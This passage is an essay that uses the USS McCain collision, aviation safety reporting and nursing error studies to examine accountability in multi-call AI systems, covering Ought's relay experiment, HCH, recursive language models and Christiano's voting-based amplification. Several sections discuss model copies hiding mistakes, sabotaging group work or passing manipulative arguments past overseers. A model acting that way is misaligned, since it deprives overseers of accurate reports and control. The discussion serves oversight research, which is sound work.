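| Officer of the deck, in charge of the ship's safety and navigation | Qualified three weeks earlier | The steering had just changed to another mode |
| Conning officer, who gives the steering orders | Became an officer two months earlier | The propellers were turning at different speeds |
| Boatswain's mate of the watch, a senior enlisted supervisor | On loan from the cruiser Antietam | The steering had moved along with the engines |
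| Helmsman | Enlisted six months earlier, qualified seven weeks earlier | The next station had the steering |
| Lee helmsman | On loan from the Antietam, qualified eight weeks earlier | He had the steering, and the throttles were not linked |

The Antietam had a different steering system, and the Navy found that the borrowed sailors' training did not make up for the difference. The captain had signed the boatswain's mate's qualification card on the day he arrived. But permanent crew members misunderstood the system too. The NTSB, in a passage that TechSpot quotes, took this as evidence of "a more fundamental issue" with training and qualification. Sailors could qualify on the McCain without showing they could transfer control between stations.

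The chief responsible for training them, Jeffery Butler, had learned the system from a tutorial of about an hour and the technical manuals. USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018) reports that the McCain was then the only ship in its fleet with this system, and that the crew requested help from technicians who never came. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to move steering between bridge stations, and the technical manual did not explain how to link the throttles.

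Two airline pilots who have never met can fly together because both have learned the same routine, but the McCain's crew had no adequate routine for the step that went wrong. They were also tired. According to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019), the lee helmsman had not slept the night before, and the 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of rest in the previous 24.

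### When a role and the equipment disagree

After 05:20:39, the helmsman was responsible for steering but could not control the rudder. The lee helmsman controlled it but did not know this, and steering was not his duty. Nobody was steering the ship, even though both men were doing roughly what their roles required.

The emergency procedure failed for a similar reason. Its first step was to press the button, but the helmsman thought this would send control to the stern. The officer of the deck knew the procedure, but she told him to skip that step because she believed the steering was still in "backup manual" mode. It had been in that mode since 04:36, but the mistaken transfer had put it into a computer-assisted mode less than a minute before.

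Backup manual mode had also made the mistake easier because it let any station take control on its own, whereas the computer-assisted modes required people at both stations to act before control could move. The captain preferred backup manual because he thought it gave a more direct connection to the steering, and he said captains of similar ships felt the same. The Navy's written guidance named computer-assisted steering as the normal mode, but backup manual was common in practice.

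Nobody was checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders, even though the bridge had extra supervisors. The second-in-command was there, and an evaluator, like those on the Navy's other navigation teams, had joined the watch about an hour earlier. Before the ship entered the strait, three officers had advised the captain to call up a larger and more specialised team, but he rejected their advice. The Navy concluded that the collision would have been unlikely if he had called up that team. No senior officer objected when he then divided the controls in heavy traffic without discussing it beforehand.

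Model calls can have the same fault. A prompt may assign one call to check a file that only another call has permission to open. To prevent this, a program could read the current permissions from the system before each call and put them in the prompt.

### Who was punished and what changed

The Navy charged the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, with negligent homicide, but dropped the charge under a plea agreement. *Former McCain CO sentenced at court martial for fatal collision* (Simkins, 2018) reports that Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a reprimand, forfeited $6,000 in pay and agreed to request retirement. His lawyer asked for a sentence that reflected "the small slice of responsibility he has". Butler also pleaded guilty to dereliction and lost one rank, though he had not been on the bridge. An admiral found the second-in-command guilty of dereliction at a hearing outside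 the courts and reprimanded him, according to *McCain second-in-command found guilty of dereliction charge* (Navy Times, 2018).

In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to the poor training and procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The board recommended that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, that the Navy write down how to transfer control, and that sailors demonstrate the transfer before they qualify.

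The Navy decided to bring back physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who called the touchscreen design "overly complex" and said that throttles were the fleet's most common request. With physical levers, a sailor can more easily tell whether both propellers have been given the same order. Fatigue has been harder to reduce. The US Government Accountability Office made eight recommendations about it in 2021. Its *Navy Readiness* (2023) found that the Navy had carried out four of them and that many ships were still short of sailors.

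Punishing Butler could not have taught the next crew how to link the throttles, but new levers and written procedures could help every later crew, including people who had never heard of the case. The Navy made these changes only after ten deaths. An organisation would rather learn about such a weakness from a crew that noticed it in time to prevent an accident, but that crew may have reason to keep quiet.

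### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles Airport in cloud when its pilots misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the crew reported it to United, which warned all its pilots, but there was no way to pass the warning on to TWA.

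The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that the programme failed. The FAA could punish the pilots it was asking to report their own mistakes, and many people in aviation thought it had misused data from an earlier study. It therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976.

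Anyone can report an incident, including air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA analysts may contact the reporter with questions before they return the strip as a receipt and remove other identifying details from the report. The FAA has agreed not to ask for the names, and there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

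A report can also protect its author from a penalty. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend his or her licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
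- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with names still attached. Such a scheme would therefore not have protected the McCain's crew after the collision. It could have protected a sailor who had earlier transferred steering control by mistake without causing an accident.

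Under the original waiver, between 1976 and 1979, one report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end this "blanket immunity" because it interfered with enforcement. The president of a pilots' association called the plan "a blow against safety and a return to ignorance", and Bond settled for a compromise. Under the present rules, each person has to file their own report to be protected.

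The narrower waiver did not stop people from reporting. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records an increase from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a usual rate of more than 10,000 a month and a total of over 2.3 million. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. The growth suggests that people will report without complete immunity, although more flights and easier electronic forms may also have contributed to it.

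NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts based on the reports. In 1979, an alert led an airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet. The number of accidents the system has prevented is much harder to determine, and NASA does not claim to know it. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to send them.

### Why better units can report more errors

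Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, ran into this problem in hospitals while researching *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). She expected well-led nursing units to make fewer drug errors, and studied eight units in two hospitals using a survey based on one for cockpit crews. Separately, medical investigators spent six months looking for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff.

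Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher detected error rates. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their rank correlation with the coaching ratings was 0.74, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. Ratings of the unit's performance and relationships gave similar results.

Good coaching probably doesn't cause nurses to hang the wrong bag. Edmondson's explanation is that a detected error has to happen and then come to light:

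detected errors = errors made × share that come to light

Suppose one unit makes 20 errors per thousand patient days and half of them are detected, while another makes 30 and a tenth are detected. The investigators would count 10 errors in the first unit and 3 in the second, so the safer unit would appear to have more than three times the error rate.

Edmondson found some support for this explanation when she separated the errors by how investigators had learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but a statistically insignificant 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and this ranking was close to the ranking by detected errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made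 her feel "on trial".

With only eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance, and a direct measure of willingness to report was not significantly related to the error rate. Edmondson also acknowledges that the study can't separate errors made from errors detected, so the well-led units may have made fewer errors, more, or about the same number. The study still shows why a low count of reported errors is poor evidence of safety.

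The aviation figures are ambiguous in the same way. NASA treated a record number of reports in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. In a smaller scheme, monthly reports fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that members may have been flying more safely or reporting less. If either a rise or a fall can be good news, the number of reports alone can't show whether safety has improved.

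### Does blame make people careful?

Many people believe that sailors and pilots take care because they will have to answer for the result. The Navy treats a captain's responsibility for the ship as absolute. Someone who expects to face a court martial has a reason to study the manual and ask for more training, and a lenient system may weaken that reason. In the comments under the USNI News report on Butler's trial, one reader called for "an Admiral Byng moment", referring to the British admiral executed in 1757 for failing to do his utmost in battle. Another reader credited the execution with decades of naval victories, though the victories could have had many other causes.

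Supporters of confidential reporting reply that people hide errors out of fear, so others can't learn from them. In Edmondson's account, this can become a cycle, because the teams that most need to improve are the least likely to reveal their mistakes. The McCain's sister ship Fitzgerald nearly collided with another vessel in mid-May 2017, and its leaders made no effort to find out why. A month later, the Fitzgerald collided with a cargo ship, and seven sailors died. The Navy found that members of the watch had noticed others' mistakes but had not pressed the point, though it did not say whether fear was the reason.

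Much of this disagreement concerns different kinds of mistake. A penalty can influence a choice, such as the captain's decision not to call up the larger team, but it can't give a lee helmsman knowledge that nobody taught him, and he already had good reason to fear a collision. The ASRS rules make roughly the same distinction, since they protect inadvertent violations and exclude deliberate ones.

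It is not always clear whether conduct counts as inadvertent. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a pilot who did not deliberately break a rule but still lost the waiver because a judge decided that the conduct was not inadvertent. The waiver could also make some people less careful about avoiding honest mistakes. The reports can't show whether it does, because more mistakes and more candour would both increase the number of reports. The case for the waiver seems strongest where the authorities would otherwise never hear of the mistake, since they gain information and give up little chance to punish.

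### Three functions of accountability

Accountability deters carelessness, helps investigators trace errors to their source, and corrects the people who made them. An operator can log everything that passes between model calls but can't punish a call, so these three functions need different substitutes.

Training can reward careful behaviour in advance, but making the careless action impossible is a more dependable substitute for deterrence. The McCain's computer-assisted modes did this when they required action at both stations. A program can also block the transfer of a task from one call to another until both have confirmed what is being transferred. Deterrence still matters for the people who design and run the system. An operator who switches off the confirmation step to save time is in much the same position as a captain who chooses backup manual mode, and should answer for the result.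 The developer should answer for careless model behaviour that the operator could not have foreseen.

Errors are easier to trace in model calls than in a ship's crew. The destroyer's records show to the second when steering control moved to another station, but not who moved it. Both the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate said they had been transferring only engine control. A complete log of model calls would show which call produced the error, along with its input and output. Investigators could also rerun that call with one sentence changed to see whether the error disappeared, which they can't do with a sailor.

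A log does not show which of its thousands of entries are mistakes, though. In aviation, the person reporting picks out the mistakes and can often explain what they were thinking. A new call to the same model has no memory of the earlier one, so its explanation is only a guess based on the log. Calls could flag steps that might be wrong as they work, and developers could avoid penalising them for it, much as the FAA does with pilots. But the number of flags would be as ambiguous as the number of drug errors in Edmondson's units, because a new version of a model that reports fewer mistakes may still make just as many. To find out, someone needs to check a sample of the work independently, as the investigators did with the patients' charts. The operator should be held responsible if nobody keeps or reads the logs.

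Explaining an error to a stateless call does not help later calls, because nothing carries over when the call ends. Someone has to change what later calls receive, such as the prompt or the tools, or retrain the model. Such a change can reach every later call at once, whereas United's warning reached only United's pilots. A bad correction spreads just as fast, so each correction needs testing on old cases before anyone relies on it.

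The power to make these corrections is often divided. A company that rents a model from its developer can rewrite the prompt but usually can't change the weights. It should be held responsible for repeating an error that a better prompt or an added check would have prevented. The developer has to fix faults in the model itself, but it has to hear about them first. TWA's pilots never received United's warning because no organisation had the job of passing it on, and companies that use the same model could miss each other's warnings for the same reason.

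## Relay programming and recursive language models

Between September and November 2018, Ought had programmers work with no memory of what had been done ten minutes earlier, whereas the sailors and pilots in these accidents could remember what they had been doing.

### Ten minutes each

In Ought's experiment, 103 volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short computer program. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem and then handed it to someone who had never seen it. The next player received a shared document of notes and the code written so far. A relay ended when a player's program produced the right answer, which the website checks automatically.

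The players started 40 problems and solved four. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay took 48 hours of work in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is about as much time as one person might have needed. But the players spread their time unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people.

Some AI safety researchers had expected this. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah predicted that a five-hour problem would take more than 50 times as long in a relay, or over 1,500 turns. Shah thought a 45-minute problem would be much more manageable. Buck Shlegeris, who proposed the game, thought the slowdown would depend on the work. Building the visible part of an app, for example, might take less than twice as long, because the steps are obvious and come in a clear order.

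The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, such as 45656, neighbouring digits differ by one. A pandigital number contains all ten digits, and the problem is to count the numbers below a very large limit that are both. The players' program recorded which digits a number contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent, and that line was still there when the last player finished. Ought believed this bug had probably contributed to the failure, since it was hard to find in ten minutes in such a large and complex problem.

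The smallest number that qualifies is 9876543210. Its only 9 is at the front, so a program with this bug would treat the 9 as missing and leave the number out. No other ten-digit number qualifies, so a test on ten-digit numbers would probably have given 0 instead of 1. A player might have had time to run this test, but would first have had to suspect that part of the program. The players passed on the mistake along with their progress because both were in the shared code.

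### What helped the players

One player compared the relay to returning to one's own project after a long break without good notes. Some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and in a few cases reading everything took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a well-defined job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Bugs were harder to hand over because finding one often required understanding both the problem and the code.

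Players also found ways to reduce the reading. They labelled their notes and crossed out text so that others could see what to skip, and some used their turns to tidy the document and write out the next steps. On the Prize Strings problem, players quickly built on one another's work and had the answer after three attempts. On another problem, they made 13 attempts and their final answer was off by only 0.00000001.

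Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on problems like these. It had not rigorously compared relays with people working alone, and players might have improved with practice. The choice of problems, the teams or the software could also have caused the failures.

The relay was also a chain and not a tree, so every player inherited the whole problem instead of a self-contained part of it. Ought describes this arrangement as "iteration" and writes three turns on a problem x as

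H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Each worker H receives the problem, the number of turns left and the previous worker's partial answer. In 2019 Ought moved on to trees of sub-tasks, using software that showed each person only one sub-task.

### Would copies work together better than colleagues?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks anyone who has worked at a large company should have expected the relay to fail. In a deliberately one-sided attack on HCH and similar schemes, Wentworth argues that people are bad at dividing unfamiliar problems into parts that others can solve separately. For instance, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but one person who knows both would usually write a better contract than the two together. Businesses have had strong reasons for centuries to solve this problem, but Wentworth sees no good general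 solution.

A relay player told Wentworth that progress mostly didn't accumulate. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If so, some of the four successes owed more to individual skill than to shared work. But this account is second-hand, and it doesn't fit Prize Strings.

An engineer who joined the debate described teams of ten whose members constantly had to explain things to each other. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and only someone who understood both could see that. The engineer thought that replacing the ten people with 100 who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

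Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, objected that Wentworth relied too much on human organisations. Economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organisations to their members' competing interests. An employee may exaggerate their share of a success or blame someone else for a failure. Copies that share one goal would have no motive to do this. An ideal tree also has unlimited free labour, so explanations and checks can be as long as necessary.

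Wentworth replied that people who share a goal still need to find out whose work made the result better or worse. Small start-ups whose employees trusted one another had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic whose residents trusted each other to be honest but spent hours every week negotiating rules about walks and takeaway food. They eventually replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each "microcovid", a unit of infection risk, which ended most of the negotiation. Much of the difficulty had been working out how bad each activity was for the others.

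The relay gives Wentworth some support. Its players were volunteers who wanted the same answer and had no obvious reason to compete, but they still struggled to use one another's work. The 41 players overlooked their bug even though they had no rival interests that might have led them to hide mistakes.

Shah also defended the approach by noting that a company has to teach a new procedure to each employee, while a developer who finds a good procedure for one copy of a model can use it with every copy. Wentworth agreed, but said proposals that depend on this advantage should make it central and test it. Shah added that if each instance can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) instances. Wentworth doubted that size would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

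Another defender suggested that an ideal tree could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on checking, with many teams criticising one another's answers. Wentworth answered that the person at the top still has to recognise good work. Someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably can't choose a trustworthy adviser to do it for them.

Even well-meaning copies can pass on bad answers. Suppose one ignores its question and replies with an argument it thinks the person at the top urgently needs to hear. If other copies find the argument convincing, they pass it upwards. In a very large tree, the arguments that reach the top will tend to be the most persuasive, whether or not they are correct.

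### How much each copy should read

Some versions of Christiano's plan try to block such arguments by limiting what each copy can read. The researcher William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer, the person who splits up the questions. A high-bandwidth overseer can read anything that fits into the time they have, which is between 15 minutes and a day. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, finite set, though they can pass on longer material without looking at it.

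Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ messages would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ would probably not be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are

10,000² = 10⁸

messages of two words, and 10²⁸ messages of seven words. An overseer limited to two words at a time is hard to manipulate, and researchers could in principle check its response to every possible message.

Wei Dai pointed out that such an overseer would lose much of people's tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't spell out, because much of it works only when they see the whole task. A translator, for example, chooses a word by reading the sentence around it. Christiano grants that a low-bandwidth overseer would translate less well, and suggests that it could consult human translators. He also thinks it could recognise a cat in a picture through a long series of small questions, such as whether two lines meet at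 60 degrees, though people don't recognise cats this way.

Saunders concludes that a low-bandwidth system would no longer learn from people how to reason. People would first have to work out explicitly how they reason. On the Navy ships, an experienced sailor could look at a chart and see that the ship would not get home in time. Someone who could read only two words of the problem at a time could not make that check.

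### How a recursive language model works

A relay player had to read the accumulated notes to use them. In the recursive language models that Zhang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, the model can use stored material without reading all of it. The design works as follows:

1. The system loads the long text into a variable in a Python session, which keeps its variables from one command to the next.
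2. The main call, known as the root, receives a short description of the text, including its length and opening words.
3. The root writes code to inspect parts of the text, and the session runs the code.
4. The code can send pieces of the text to new calls and store their answers in other variables.
5. The root sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints, and writes more code until it has an answer.

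Suppose the text is a list of 5,000 questions, and the task is to count how many of them ask for a place. The root might write:

```
labels = []
for i in range(0, 5000, 100):
    labels += ask_model("What does each question ask for?",
                        questions[i:i+100])
answer = labels.count("place")
```

The code makes 50 calls, each reading 100 questions. The root doesn't need to read the labels, because ordinary code counts them. The calls are stateless, but their results stay in a variable until the root needs them, much as the speed bugs in a cockpit keep the landing speeds. The root also keeps a history of its own code and the shortened outputs, so the root call follows the task from beginning to end.

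### Stored text and sub-calls in the tests

Zhang and colleagues mainly used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. They tested the system on four tasks that required reading between 23,000 and 11 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-5 itself can take in 272,000. These are the percentage scores:

| | Questions about program code | Research in 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting | Comparing pairs of entries |
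| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored text, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Stored text, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Stored text, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The third row shows what stored text and code achieve without recursion. In the research task, they account for almost all of the gain. The documents were far too long for GPT-5 to read at once, but a program can search them for the few relevant ones.

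Labelling and counting tasks are different because almost every line affects the answer and a program can't easily identify what a question is asking for. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues found that the version without sub-calls resorted to keyword searches. There were only 50 labelling tasks, so the 20-point gain from sub-calls represents ten tasks. The last column is based on only 20 tasks.

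The extra calls did not always raise the total cost. The research task cost $0.99 on average, whereas having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. The labelling task cost $0.43, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. A typical run was cheaper than a single call to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

### When recursion makes things worse

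Qwen3-Coder's score on the labelling task fell from 48 per cent with one level of sub-calls to 26 per cent with two. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and when its sub-calls also wrote code, that code had the same kind of error. It also tended to make thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Models sometimes submitted their plan as the final answer.

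Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried to reproduce the results with two other models, using 20 examples per condition, and got less favourable results. On a simple search for a number hidden in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 was always right when it read the text directly. It scored 85 per cent with one level of sub-calls and 70 per cent with two, and the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Kimi K2, which handles long texts well, fell from 86.6 to 60 per cent on labelling and counting when it worked recursively.

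One search task had a question about "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. With two levels of sub-calls, DeepSeek answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with those numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. The text contained a different number. The model had relied on its knowledge of physics when it needed to check the text, as the officers of the Royal Majesty trusted their GPS display over what they could see.

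Wang also reports that recursion raised DeepSeek's score on labelling and counting from 0 to 42.1 per cent. But Wang inspected the run that scored zero and found that the model had reached the answers, then written long explanations instead of using the required format. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about memory.

### Variables and persistent workspaces

Ought had already noticed that human workers couldn't sort a list of a million items if each one had to read everything passed along, so it suggested pointers, which are labels that workers can pass on without opening them. A variable in a recursive language model similarly lets the model pass on text without reading it.

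In Ought's persistent workspaces, each question keeps its own page even after someone has answered it. Later workers receive one page at a time and either make a small improvement or pass. If a worker changes an answer, the system marks the page that relied on it as stale, meaning that someone needs to review it. The correction can then spread step by step through the tree. Ought did not settle how to choose which page to improve next, or how much the method would help correct errors.

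Ordinary Python variables don't have such marks. Suppose the root in the counting example corrects a wrong label after computing the total. The old total stays in `answer` until the root runs the last line again. If the root returns `answer` without rerunning that line, the total will contradict the corrected labels.

Stored results reduce the work needed to recover from a failure. *Recursa* (2026) describes a system that stores its variables so it can retry a failed step without repeating the successful ones. Another design, *LCM* (2026), uses fixed software to manage memory, because letting a model write its own memory procedures causes difficulties in practice. A relay player likewise had ten minutes to decide both how to organise the notes and what to do next.

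### What recursion makes possible in principle

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues proved that recursion can greatly reduce the context a model needs at once. A model that writes out a T-step computation in one sequence needs a context roughly as long as T. With recursion, each call needs only the original input plus text that grows with the logarithm of T. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, and for a billion, about 30.

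This works because a call can find the state of one small part of the computation at one moment, such as the contents of position 37 of the memory after step 1,000,000. The answer depends only on the contents of a few positions after step 999,999, so the call makes further calls to find those. Each call has to keep track of little more than a step number and a position.

Recursion saves context, but the calls may be nested about as deeply as the computation is long, and different branches may repeat one another's work, as with Vaniver's lemmas, unless the system stores the answers. Yang and colleagues also show that a single level of sub-calls is no more powerful than a model that keeps summarising its own work. The proof covers what a tree of calls could compute if every call were correct. A real system would also need to catch errors, for example by voting at each step.

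*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares isolated and full-context models and shows how much isolation can help individual calls. Yang and colleagues trained the models on calculations of up to 595 tokens. On calculations 25 to 50 per cent longer, the isolated model was right 99.3 per cent of the time and the full-context model 24.5 per cent. On calculations more than five times as long, the isolated model was right 76.4 per cent of the time and the full-context model 9.7 per cent. In one test with a planted shortcut, the full-context model still used the shortcut in 99.3 per cent of new cases, where the shortcut no longer gave the right answer.

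In these experiments, the training examples showed how to divide each calculation, whereas the relay players had to work that out for themselves. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) comes closer to the players' situation, because its models learned by trial and error how to divide a task. Training on short texts carried over to texts 2 to 64 times longer. Stored text was usually enough when a program could do the work, but the models also needed sub-calls when the task required reading and judging every item. The root could use nearly the same program for a long text as for a short one, so each sub-call still received a small, familiar job.

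### Why the models did better than the relay players

It is tempting to conclude that the relay failed for lack of memory and that recursive language models succeed because they have it. But the players also had a place to store their work. The two arrangements differ in several other ways:

| | Relay | Recursive language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who follows the whole task | Nobody | The root |
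| How stored work gets used | The next player reads it | Code can use it unread |
| Reading in one turn | Ten pages could take all ten minutes | Up to about 500,000 characters in a sub-call |
| How to divide the task | Players had to find a way | Often the same question for each piece |

Stored state clearly helps when a text is too long to read, as the research task shows. Reading speed probably matters too, since a player who could read ten pages in a few seconds would have had almost the whole turn left for the problem.

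The model's skill also matters. In small trials by Zhang and colleagues, weaker models struggled because they couldn't write good enough code. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) tried to separate the effect of skill from that of the arrangement by first comparing two systems that both used GPT-5. On a set of labelling and counting tasks, a system whose sub-agents had their own files and tools scored 81.4 per cent, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary coding agent. Replacing GPT-5 with a stronger model raised the score to 89.8, a slightly smaller gain than the one from changing the arrangement.

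Easier decomposition may be the most important of these factors. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on long problems whose parts depend on one another, which are more like the relay's puzzles. On the mathematical problems, the model scored 26 per cent alone and only 5.6 per cent as a recursive language model. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems but kept the model and storage the same, the recursive language model's score rose to 32 per cent. The relay player who needed only to write a test for prime numbers had received similar help.

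None of these experiments isolates the effect of having one participant who stays for the whole task. Ought could have tested this by having one programmer stay on each problem and hand out ten-minute jobs to the others. The corresponding test for a recursive language model would replace the root with a fresh call every few steps and give each new call only the variables.

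## Voting among copies, from Christiano's proposal to a million-step task

A system that starts a fresh call every few steps could still be reliable if several copies did each part of the work and a program kept the majority answer. The copies would only need to be right more often than wrong and to make their mistakes on different occasions. They would not need a stake in the result, a view of the world, a role they are accountable for, or any memory of the task beyond their written input.

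Christiano proposed something like this in 2016 to deal with a weakness in his own plan. Suppose an answer depends on ten calls, each call fails 1 per cent of the time, and a single failure spoils the result. The answer then fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Iterated amplification trains the next model to match such combinations. If the new model also copied their failures, combining ten calls to it would fail 63 per cent of the time. Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of bringing the failure rate back down. He worried less about wrong sums than about a copy that stops cooperating with the people it works for, for instance by hiding mistakes instead of helping to correct them.

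### Three copies and a vote

In Christiano's remedy, three copies discuss a question, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If the copies fail independently with probability ε, the chance that at least two of them fail is

3ε² − 2ε³

When ε is 1 per cent, this comes to about 0.03 per cent, or roughly one in 3,400.

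That is the best case, because it assumes that two good copies always outvote a bad one. If they couldn't tell good proposals from bad, the system would in effect pick one of the three at random, and the failure rate would stay at 1 per cent. Even a slight ability to recognise good proposals helps, because a system can repeat the vote with groups in place of single copies, but each round triples the number of copies. If each vote only halved the failure rate, cutting it by a factor of about 1,000 would take ten rounds and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, copies.

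The timing of the vote also matters. With 30 calls, a system could run the whole ten-call computation three times and vote on the final answers, or run each call three times and vote after each one. In the best case, voting at the end fails 2.6 per cent of the time, more often than a single call does. Voting after every call fails 0.3 per cent of the time, because it stops a mistake before later calls build on it.

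For this to work, the good copies must be able to agree. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If each copy picks an answer at random and can't recognise the other good answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, because a much cleverer bad copy could steer the group towards an action whose dangers the others can't foresee. Discussion among the copies leaves each one less time to think about the question.

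A task with several steps also requires some memory. Three copies may each have a good but different plan. Once the vote selects one copy's first move, the other two lack the plan behind it, so they can't take over if that copy fails later. Christiano concluded that the copies must develop a "consensus" state, in effect a common plan that any of them could continue. This gives the method a shared memory of the task, which it had seemed to do without. The relay programmers had such a memory in their notes and code, but it also preserved a bug through all 41 turns.

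### Inputs on which every copy fails

Voting helps against random failures. Christiano gives the example of a person who, on one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Two members of a group of such people are very unlikely to feel it on the same day. But a clever argument might persuade this person to sabotage the group's work, and it would then persuade all ten copies who heard it. Voting can also raise the failure rate. If each copy gets a question wrong 60 per cent of the time, the formula for three copies gives a failure rate of 65 per cent.

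Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, which means building a group that is harder to mislead than any of its members. He proposed splitting each input into parts so simple that none could mislead the copy that reads it. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If separate copies each hold one word of a message and answer questions about that word, the group might work out what the message means without any copy seeing the phrase.

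A misleading argument is harder to handle, because some copy has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano hoped that copies could judge an abstract description of the steps, but he later wrote that the method can't work on its own. One reader doubted the general approach because a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents might not behave well. Wei Dai pointed out that splitting inputs so finely also gives up much of people's tacit knowledge.

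### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks of different sizes has to move from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution at once usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to know whether many fallible calls could carry out a very long task without an error.

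Their system, MAKER, gives each call a single move to make. The call receives the rules, the positions of all the disks, the previous move and this strategy:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The call returns its move and the new positions, which become the input to the next step. This input doesn't include how many moves came before or how many remain. Meyerson and colleagues recommend such "micro-roles" over the human-like jobs that designers often give to model calls. On the Palau, by contrast, people took responsibility for parts of the work beyond their own jobs.

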